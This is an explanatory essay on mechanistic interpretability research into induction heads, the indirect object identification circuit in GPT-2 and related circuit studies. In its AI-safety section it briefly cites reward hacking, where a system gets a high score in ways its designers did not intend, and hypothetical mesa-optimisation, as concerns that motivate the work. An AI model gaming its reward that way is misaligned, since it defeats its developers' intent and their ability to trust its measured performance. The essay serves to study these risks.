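Quanta Magazine illustrated the generality of induction with a made-up name. After "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", a one-layer model can predict "Smith" because it learned in training that names follow "Doctor". If the text says "Gigamuru" instead, the model has learned no such association. An induction head can still copy the name, because it only needs to find what followed the earlier "Doctor". Elhage told the magazine that this looked "a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm".

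Olsson and colleagues explained that the term "induction head" refers to inductive reasoning, because the head in effect generalises from earlier text.

Copying is practical to study because researchers can generate unlimited test cases with known answers. Each test can be a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself, so the model cannot use memorised phrases to predict the copy. Few other behaviours can be tested this way. A translation test, for example, needs real words in two languages, which the model may have seen together before.

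Nanda suggested on AXRP that matching is also an efficient general way for a model to search its context. If each of ten names is relevant to the other nine, a table of these relationships needs 90 entries, one for each ordered pair. A model that represents all ten as names and looks for matching representations needs only ten entries. The saving grows with the number of items. On this view, literal induction is the simplest case of a method that models also use to match meanings, as in the translation head.

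The rule's simplicity also limits what its discovery proves. A programmer could write induction in a few lines, and researchers could easily guess the algorithm once they had seen the attention pattern. Developers use neural networks largely for tasks that nobody knows how to program, and the mechanisms for those tasks may be much harder to recognise. The ablation studies of few-shot learning also showed that a rule that works for every token does not necessarily explain most of a model's abilities.

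### The same heads appear in other models

If every model had its own unrelated circuits, researchers would gain little from analysing a two-layer model that nobody uses. Olsson and colleagues repeated a comparison with biology from the Distill work. If every species of animal had a completely unrelated anatomy, biologists would have little reason to study more than humans and a few domestic animals. Earlier studies had found similar attention patterns in different language models, and Olsson and colleagues also described the weights behind the pattern in small models.

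The behavioural definition let outside researchers check whether the heads appeared in other models. Tom Lieberum looked for them in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards. These included head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters. Lieberum tested both heads on text containing the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel twice. Almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

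This replication mattered because Anthropic had not released the models in its own study. Nanda later made an "Induction Mosaic", a heat map of induction heads in 40 open-source models. Larger models had many more of these heads, though Nanda thought, from looking at the map, that they made up a slightly smaller share of all heads. In the same AXRP interview, Nanda called the induction heads paper the main evidence on whether discoveries in small models carry over to large ones.

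Connor Leahy, of Conjecture and EleutherAI, drew the same conclusion in Quanta Magazine. Jacob Hilton of OpenAI was more cautious. He said the researchers claimed only that induction heads seemed to be involved, not that these heads explained the entire mechanism.

Lieberum's replication tested the heads' behaviour but not their weights, so the GPT-2 heads that pass the test may find the match through position embeddings instead of shifted keys. Nanda pointed out that most of the 2022 evidence fits either mechanism equally well. The exception is the smeared-key experiment, which makes only the shifted-key mechanism easier to form.

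The recurrence of induction heads may also be due as much to text as to transformers. All these models learn from documents in which names and phrases repeat, so it would be surprising if none of them learned to use the repetition. In the comment on the 2022 paper, Lieberum noted that models learned induction easily from artificial data even with a context of only four tokens, and concluded that the minimum context depends mainly on how useful induction is for the data. Aoyama and colleagues' later results support this, since their models never formed induction heads from web text in contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

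### The change was large enough to affect the loss

Circuit researchers usually choose a behaviour and then look for its cause. With induction, they also had to explain a change in the whole model's loss, known as the phase change. Olsson and colleagues compared interpretability to the physics of individual particles, and scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training, to thermodynamics. They believed the phase change was the first link between the two levels. Kaplan and colleagues had found that one-layer models do not follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues thought a plausible reason was that one-layer models lack induction heads.

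A mechanism has to help with many tokens to visibly lower the average loss. If a skill improves the prediction of one token in 10,000 by 5 nats, it lowers the average loss by only 0.0005 nats. If it improves one token in 20 by 2 nats, it lowers the average loss by 0.1 nats. Induction is useful often enough to be the second kind of skill. Nanda gave the example of a repeated 30-token passage. A model that recognises the repetition from the first five tokens can predict the other 25 with near certainty, whereas most words in ordinary text are hard to predict with any confidence.

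This is a good reason to study induction, but it also makes the example unusual. Nanda told AXRP that most circuits might form suddenly, and that induction heads might simply be the ones important enough for researchers to notice. If so, the bump in the loss explains why researchers found this circuit early, but it is little evidence that the circuit develops differently from others. A circuit for a rare but dangerous behaviour could form just as quickly without visibly affecting the loss.

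### Researchers did not have to choose a task

Olsson and colleagues based their score on loss so that they could study learning from context "without depending on our specific choices of 'task'". A circuit that researchers find using a chosen set of prompts may apply only to those prompts. The definition of an induction head also avoids this problem, because it is based on behavior on random tokens, which have no subject or wording.

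Olsson and colleagues avoided picking a task by hand, but they still had to choose the training text, the two token positions for the score and the random sequences that defined an induction head. More importantly, their measure was still likely to favor a copying mechanism. Repetition is common in documents, so an average over documents gives a lot of weight to copying, as the Hapax experiment confirmed.

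The general measure helped find a mechanism that affects many predictions, but it does little to explain a particular prediction. A researcher who wants to know how a model does arithmetic eventually has to choose arithmetic problems to study.

### Induction and AI safety

Both Anthropic papers present interpretability as a way to make AI safer. Olsson and colleagues related their findings to three concerns.

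One concern for Olsson and colleagues was that a harmful behaviour could appear suddenly as a model trains or grows, which might leave developers no time to prepare. Their example was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The sudden formation of induction heads gave researchers a harmless case to examine in detail. Olsson and colleagues believed it was the first phase change in machine learning for which anyone had given a mechanistic account.

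They were also concerned that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour less predictable. Even if developers test a model thoroughly after training, a long prompt can still change what it does. This is a problem even if the model learns nothing new from the prompt and only selects an ability it already has, because the selected behaviour could be one nobody wanted or expected.

The third concern was mesa-optimisation, a hypothetical case where a model develops its own internal optimisation process. Some safety researchers had suspected that in-context learning worked this way. Olsson and colleagues found a simpler mechanism in small models, matching and copying, and saw no evidence of mesa-optimisation.

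That finding was reassuring only about the models and mechanism they had studied. In February 2023, Olah added a summary of later research to Elhage and colleagues' paper. He described work by von Oswald and colleagues in which repeated steps similar to an induction head could fit a linear model to examples in the context by simulating gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. This result does not establish that ordinary language models use such a mechanism that way, but it weakens any simple contrast between copying and optimisation.

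The safety motives explain why Anthropic studied language models and why in-context learning seemed important, but not why the first mechanism was a copying one, since nobody had identified copying as a danger. On AXRP, Nanda even worried that interpretability research might have inspired an advance in AI capabilities. Nanda mentioned a paper on S4, a competitor to the transformer, that devoted a significant part to comparing S4 with induction heads. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* treats a similar development as a success, crediting the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, the family to which S4 belongs.

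### Did researchers look where the light was good?

The most serious criticism of the choice is that the researchers studied what was easiest to analyze rather than what was most likely to explain the model. They removed the part of the transformer they could not understand, found a mechanism in what was left, and then made that mechanism the centre of their account of in-context learning.

Elhage and colleagues conceded much of this from the start. MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with MLPs, so researchers can understand less than a third of the parameters without studying MLPs. In the 2023 summary, Olah still called the lack of progress on MLPs the paper's biggest weakness. By then, Black and colleagues had found that typical neurons in transformers respond to several unrelated things, and Olah was relieved that other researchers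 had run into the same difficulty. Researchers had also had isolated successes. For example, Miller and Neo identified a neuron that helps predict the word "an".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of both papers, similarly recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the team "immediately" found mechanisms for copying and sequential pattern-matching, along with some neurons that had clear meanings. Most neurons, however, were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The team attributed this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across shared neurons. The problem held up progress until researchers began to use sparse autoencoders to identify combinations of neurons with clearer meanings. Anthropic used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial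 model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

The criticism is right about why attention came first. Starting with MLPs in 2021 would probably have produced much less, because the methods researchers later used to make progress on them did not yet exist for language models. An early success also let researchers check their tools before turning to harder parts of the model.

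The criticism is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the findings. The researchers discovered induction heads in models without MLPs, but then also found them in models with MLPs and up to 13 billion parameters. Later ablations confirmed that the heads affect predictions in large models, particularly late in a text. A component's parameter count is also a poor guide to its importance for a given behaviour. An MLP of any size cannot use a name from earlier in the text until an attention head has brought it forward.

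The criticism most weakens the idea that induction heads are typical. They follow a short rule, have a distinctive attention pattern and are used often, all of which made them easier to find and explain. Success with them is weak evidence that the same methods would work well on a mechanism that is rare, spread over many components or dependent on MLPs.

People judge the field differently in retrospect, partly because they expect different things of it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is the harshest, claiming that no interpretability finding has "stood the test of time". This is too sweeping for induction heads. Researchers have continued to find them in new models and to confirm that they match and copy, although the larger claim that they produce most in-context learning has held up less well. In the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*,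 one participant cited them as evidence that models have real structure that people can understand, but added that models also seem very messy and was unsure how to reconcile the two impressions.

### In what sense induction heads founded a field

Induction heads helped found transformer circuit analysis by giving researchers a worked example that others could reproduce, along with a set of terms and tests. The Distill researchers had already explained the circuit for curve detectors in a neural network, and other attention heads with recognisable functions were already known. Nanda considered the 2021 paper's account of induction heads secondary to its general framework for taking a transformer apart.

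Most of the terms came from the framework, but induction made their purpose clear. K-composition, for example, is easier to understand as the step that lets "ley" match a later "urs" than as a product of matrices. Studies of quite different heads, including work on sycophancy, hallucination and copy suppression, still use these terms.

Software made the example easy to reproduce. Elhage and colleagues used Garcon, an internal Anthropic system for inspecting models of any size, and released the visualisation library PySvelte. Nanda later developed TransformerLens, a public library for recording and editing a model's internal activations. The basic induction score is easy to compute from those activations. Nanda also wanted someone to compute such simple scores for every head in a range of open models and publish them as a wiki.

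Induction heads are also used in teaching. Elhage and colleagues published exercises with their paper, and the Bau Lab, a university research group, has a chapter for students on induction heads and in-context learning. Induction heads also come up in arguments about whether neural networks understand anything. In the 2023 summary, Olah suggested that this was because they are a concrete intermediate case, in which a network implements an algorithm.

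Perhaps the most lasting use of induction heads has been as a test case for new methods. Redwood Research used them to demonstrate causal scrubbing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used them for path patching, and Kamath and colleagues looked for them in 2025 when they began to trace attention through features. A known mechanism makes a good test because a method that fails to find it is probably faulty. Each of these tests also revealed something that the simple two-head account had missed, so researchers have continued to study induction heads as well as use them as a benchmark.

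However, induction is a fairly easy test of a method. Researchers already know which heads to examine and what those heads should do, and they can generate as many suitable texts as they need. They have none of these advantages when the mechanism is unknown, so a method can work well on induction heads and still fail to discover anything new.

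## Task-specific behaviours compared with induction

Many later circuit studies began with a particular task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). IOI is still a common test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because each answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and results can be checked against earlier findings.

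Induction seems general and IOI specific, but "general" can refer to at least four things:

- the range of inputs on which a mechanism acts
- the number of models that have it
- whether researchers had to choose a task in order to find it
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers

Induction heads act on far more text than the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit and occur in more models. The two lines of research differ less in how they chose their tasks, and the IOI study covers more of its target behaviour than the induction work does.

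### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because a simple procedure solves it: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher, which makes it about 35 times as likely.

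To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the logits using path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced the signal from one head to a later component with the corresponding signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the connection mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found.

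The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it occurred before |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Signal the same thing by another route |
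| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | "to" | Names | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | "to" | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John. Without the S-inhibition heads, the name movers would divide their attention more evenly between the names. When Wang and colleagues patched the connections from the four S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

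The circuit uses all three kinds of composition that Elhage and colleagues described. Previous-token heads supply the keys of the induction heads, the induction and duplicate-token heads supply the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers.

### Induction heads inside the circuit

The induction heads in this circuit attend according to the induction rule. At the second "John", they attend to "went", the token that followed the first "John". Copying "went" would make the model predict "John went" again, which does not help it identify who received the drink. Later heads instead use the output to determine where "John" appeared before.

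Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads to test what information these heads pass on. When the replacements carried altered information about position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads directly. When the replacements came from sentences with different names in the same positions, it fell by less than 8% of that drop. The induction and duplicate-token heads therefore pass on where the earlier name appeared, but hardly any information about which name it was.

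Earlier work on induction made this part of the circuit easier to recognise. Two of the heads showed both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, the standard test. Path patching showed that two earlier heads, which attended mainly to the previous token, affected the answer through the induction heads' keys at "went". This is evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use shifted keys, although Olsson and colleagues had reported signs of a different route through position embeddings. But Wang and colleagues did not check the weights or work out how the heads' output comes to carry a position.

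Induction explains part of the behaviour in IOI, but nobody could have deduced its role there from the induction rule alone. The standard test on random tokens can also miss what a head does on other text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* uses two of the IOI name movers as an example.

### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit, one of which is faithfulness. A circuit is faithful if its average logit difference is close to that of the whole model. To measure the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average on sentences with three unrelated names. The two logit differences were 0.46 apart, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

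A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to give the right answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect score for faithfulness. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads are missing from both. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit, this quantity should be small:

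$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

Removing all the name movers from the model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup name movers took over. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was even more faithful than the full circuit, with a gap of 0.1 between its logit difference and the model's, but it did much worse on completeness.

The full circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. It was clearly incomplete by a stricter test, in which they searched for the sets whose removal would do the most damage. For some of these sets, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

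The third criterion, minimality, is that every head is needed. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads.

These tests left the MLP layers in place. The model could usually still do the task when any one MLP after the first layer was removed, but it failed when all of them were removed, and the circuit does not explain why. The logit difference also stays the same when something raises the logits of both names equally, so it tests how the model favours Mary over John, but not how it predicts that a person's name should come next.

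### Repeating both names

If the model simply discards repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the problem. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

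The model still got most of them right, which the three-step procedure does not explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the whole model with the isolated circuit on similar prompts. Their logit differences were:

| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
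| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit seems to generalise better than the full model because of how researchers isolate it. They keep the connections that mattered in the original sentences and replace the rest with averages. Only "John" was repeated in those sentences, so the circuit keeps the path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but has no such path from a second "Mary". The isolated circuit cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated, so it always suppresses "John". In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

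Nainani and colleagues called this effect "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second occurrence of the subject. The new circuits they found on the altered prompts contained every head in the original circuit and added only connections from the extra tokens. The original and new circuits shared 92% of their connections when "Mary" occurred twice and 85% when it occurred three times.

The heads therefore generalised to the new prompts better than the three-step procedure meant to explain them, which fails there. A researcher who looked only at which heads were involved, or only at the isolated circuit's high score, would miss the failure.

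### Other tasks and other models

If every task had its own circuit, researchers would have to explain as many circuits as there are tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether this was the case in GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first found that GPT-2 Medium also has the IOI circuit, with some differences. The most important head was a negative name mover that attended only to the second mention of the subject, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small attended to all the names.

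In a different task, the prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. Both this task and IOI require the model to notice a repeated word and use it to choose which of several words to copy. The repetition directs the name movers' attention away from the repeated name in IOI, but towards the colour of the repeated object in the colour task.

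When Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task, the two circuits contained 32 distinct heads and shared 25 (78%) of them. The shared heads included induction heads, duplicate-token heads and most of the heads that copy the answer. The colour task used three heads that gather information from the question instead of three inhibition heads and the negative name mover.

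GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act more as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence than the overlap, because the researchers used what they had learned from one task to improve the model's performance on another.

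The colour task is similar in structure to the IOI task, though, and Merullo and colleagues picked it for that reason. They noted that the circuit Hanna and colleagues found for a "greater than" task has almost nothing in common with the IOI circuit.

The circuit may also be absent from some models. An informal forum discussion, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, describes a model the same size as GPT-2 Small that performs IOI by combining MLPs. Participants thought GPT-Neo was unusual in other ways, possibly because its developers trained it without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout causes backup heads, but GPT-Neo reportedly has some too.

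### Comparing the two explanations

| | Induction heads | IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any text in which a token recurs | Sentences that repeat one of two names |
| Models | Every ordinary model with two or more layers in the 2022 study, and many since | GPT-2 Small and Medium, but perhaps not GPT-Neo |
| Choice of task | Random tokens to define the heads, ordinary text to measure in-context learning | A sentence type chosen by the researchers |
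| Coverage | 35% to 89% of the heads' benefit in a two-layer model | 87% of the logit difference in GPT-2 Small |

Text that calls for induction is far more common than IOI sentences. Nearly a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' training text completed a token pair that had already appeared. Nobody seems to have counted IOI sentences, but a Redwood Research employee who had skimmed at least 10,000 passages of web text thought the exact task was not central to what the model does.

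The percentages in the last row measure different things. The induction figures come from Redwood's causal scrubbing tests of one type of head in a toy model. The IOI figure covers the route from the names to the answer in a model people had used for real text, but only on sentences from the 15 templates. Studies that remove induction heads from larger models show how much the predictions depend on those heads, but do not test an explanation of how the heads work.

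The IOI researchers could aim for an end-to-end account because they had narrowed the question to prompts where they knew the right answer, the wrong answer to compare it with, and the position where the model predicts the answer. An induction head can contribute to predictions in any kind of text, so there is no single answer to trace back from.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Wang and colleagues worked with a model of about 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers subjects from high school biology to accounting.

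Such a question requires the model to know which answer is correct and to give the letter beside it. Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do the second part:

| Parameters | Accuracy when choosing the letter | Accuracy when choosing the answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives 25% accuracy. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the large model gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter, but not how it knows the answer. They found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total direct contribution towards the correct letter. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question to another recovered almost all of the model's performance.

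Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. An earlier head brings information about the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. The methods therefore worked, at least for the final steps, on a model about 600 times as large as GPT-2 Small.

The researchers were less able to explain what the heads were matching. On ordinary questions, they could reduce each head's queries, keys and values to three dimensions without loss of performance. The queries and keys seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "third item". If so, the heads should work equally well when random letters replace A, B, C and D, but the explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour with random letters.

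The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests a possible reason why such descriptions fail. When Luger and colleagues examined it on a broad sample of text, none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. This shows how testing a head only on exam questions can lead researchers to describe it too narrowly, though it doesn't explain the Chinchilla result, which involves a different head in a different model.

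### The dispute over narrow distributions

Researchers had already argued about this danger in 2023, in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's objection to skip-trigrams. Olah wanted interpretability to establish whether a model is safe on inputs unlike those already tested, so one of his biggest worries was explanations that hold only for a narrow set of prompts. He recalled an early, casual look at how language models do arithmetic. When he gave a model only arithmetic expressions, parts of it seemed to have clear functions. On the full range of training text, those parts were often mainly doing other things.

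Another participant replied that induction had the same weakness, because Elhage and colleagues had also described what part of a model does on a particular kind of text, and induction heads do an unknown amount of other work. The participant added that induction applies to a far larger range of text than IOI. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* gives the first point some support, since it begins by choosing the distribution on which to explain the heads.

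Olah disagreed "moderately". He thought that "most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads", though they might have some secondary functions. He based this on an informal look at many random examples of text. He also distinguished between a head that has several functions and one that researchers have described imprecisely. For example, a neuron labelled a golden retriever detector might turn out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds of dog, which would make the label wrong but still leave the neuron with a single function. He argued that evidence of longer matches in induction heads similarly pointed to an imprecise description rather than several functions. The participant later agreed that the causal scrubbing results did not bear on whether the heads had other functions.

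Later measurements only partly support Olah's claim. Oskin found heads in Mistral-7B that specialise in induction, but most heads mixed several operations. Luger and colleagues found examples of both situations that Olah described. The answer-selection head appears to have one function that researchers first described too narrowly, while the line-width head also handles years and long words. Researchers can broaden a narrow description, but if a head has unrelated functions, removing it to stop one behaviour may damage the others.

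A narrow test can also identify a real behaviour of a head without explaining everything the head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one did not. In 98% of them, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happened because the head's weights made a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities. However, many examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

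In the same 2023 discussion, the Redwood employee asked whether studying a real model on a narrow task was any better than training a small model on that task alone. Olah said he might prefer the small model. In a language model, other mechanisms that share the same components can become active as soon as the text changes. A model trained on one task has fewer of these other mechanisms, though it may not resemble the large model.

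In Adhikari's later experiments, a one-layer model with two heads perfectly solved a simplified version of IOI, while GPT-2 Small uses 26 heads spread over many layers for the original task. The small model shows that a simple solution exists, but studying it could not have revealed GPT-2's backup heads or its use of induction heads as pointers, because both depend on what GPT-2 had learned from ordinary text.

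### Factual recall as another early target

Some research of this kind started with behaviours other than induction. In February 2022, between the two Anthropic papers, Meng, Bau and colleagues released *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They studied how a language model recalls particular facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. They traced much of this recall to MLP layers in the middle of the model, and edited the weights to change individual facts the model recalled.

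Meng and colleagues chose a specific behaviour to study before Wang and colleagues did, and it depended on the MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues had left out of their models. Lieberum and colleagues later cited both Meng's group and Wang's for activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. Wang and colleagues described path patching as a generalisation of causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues had applied to language models in 2020.

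Many of the methods for tracing a chosen behaviour therefore came from outside work on induction heads, and studies of factual recall would probably have led researchers to examine specific tasks even if nobody had discovered induction heads.

### What each kind of target is good for

A specific task is useful for testing whether an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues found backup heads by removing the name movers and seeing that the model still gave the right answer. On ordinary text, many mechanisms affect each prediction, so it would have been harder to notice that one group of heads had replaced another. They compared detailed studies like theirs to research on model organisms in biology, where work on one species can lead to discoveries about many.

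A general mechanism is more useful than a task-specific one for studying an unfamiliar model. Researchers can look for induction heads without knowing the model's intended use, then check whether those heads take part in a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this for IOI, and Merullo and colleagues found induction heads again in the colour task. If most circuits contain parts that researchers already know, each new circuit should take less work to explain.

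Safety research often has to begin with a narrow question, such as why a model gave one dangerous answer. The natural place to start looking for the components responsible is the prompts that produced it. But as the Redwood employee pointed out, explaining strange behaviour on a few prompts will probably require referring to what the model does on a much broader range of text. The components may have developed because they were useful there.
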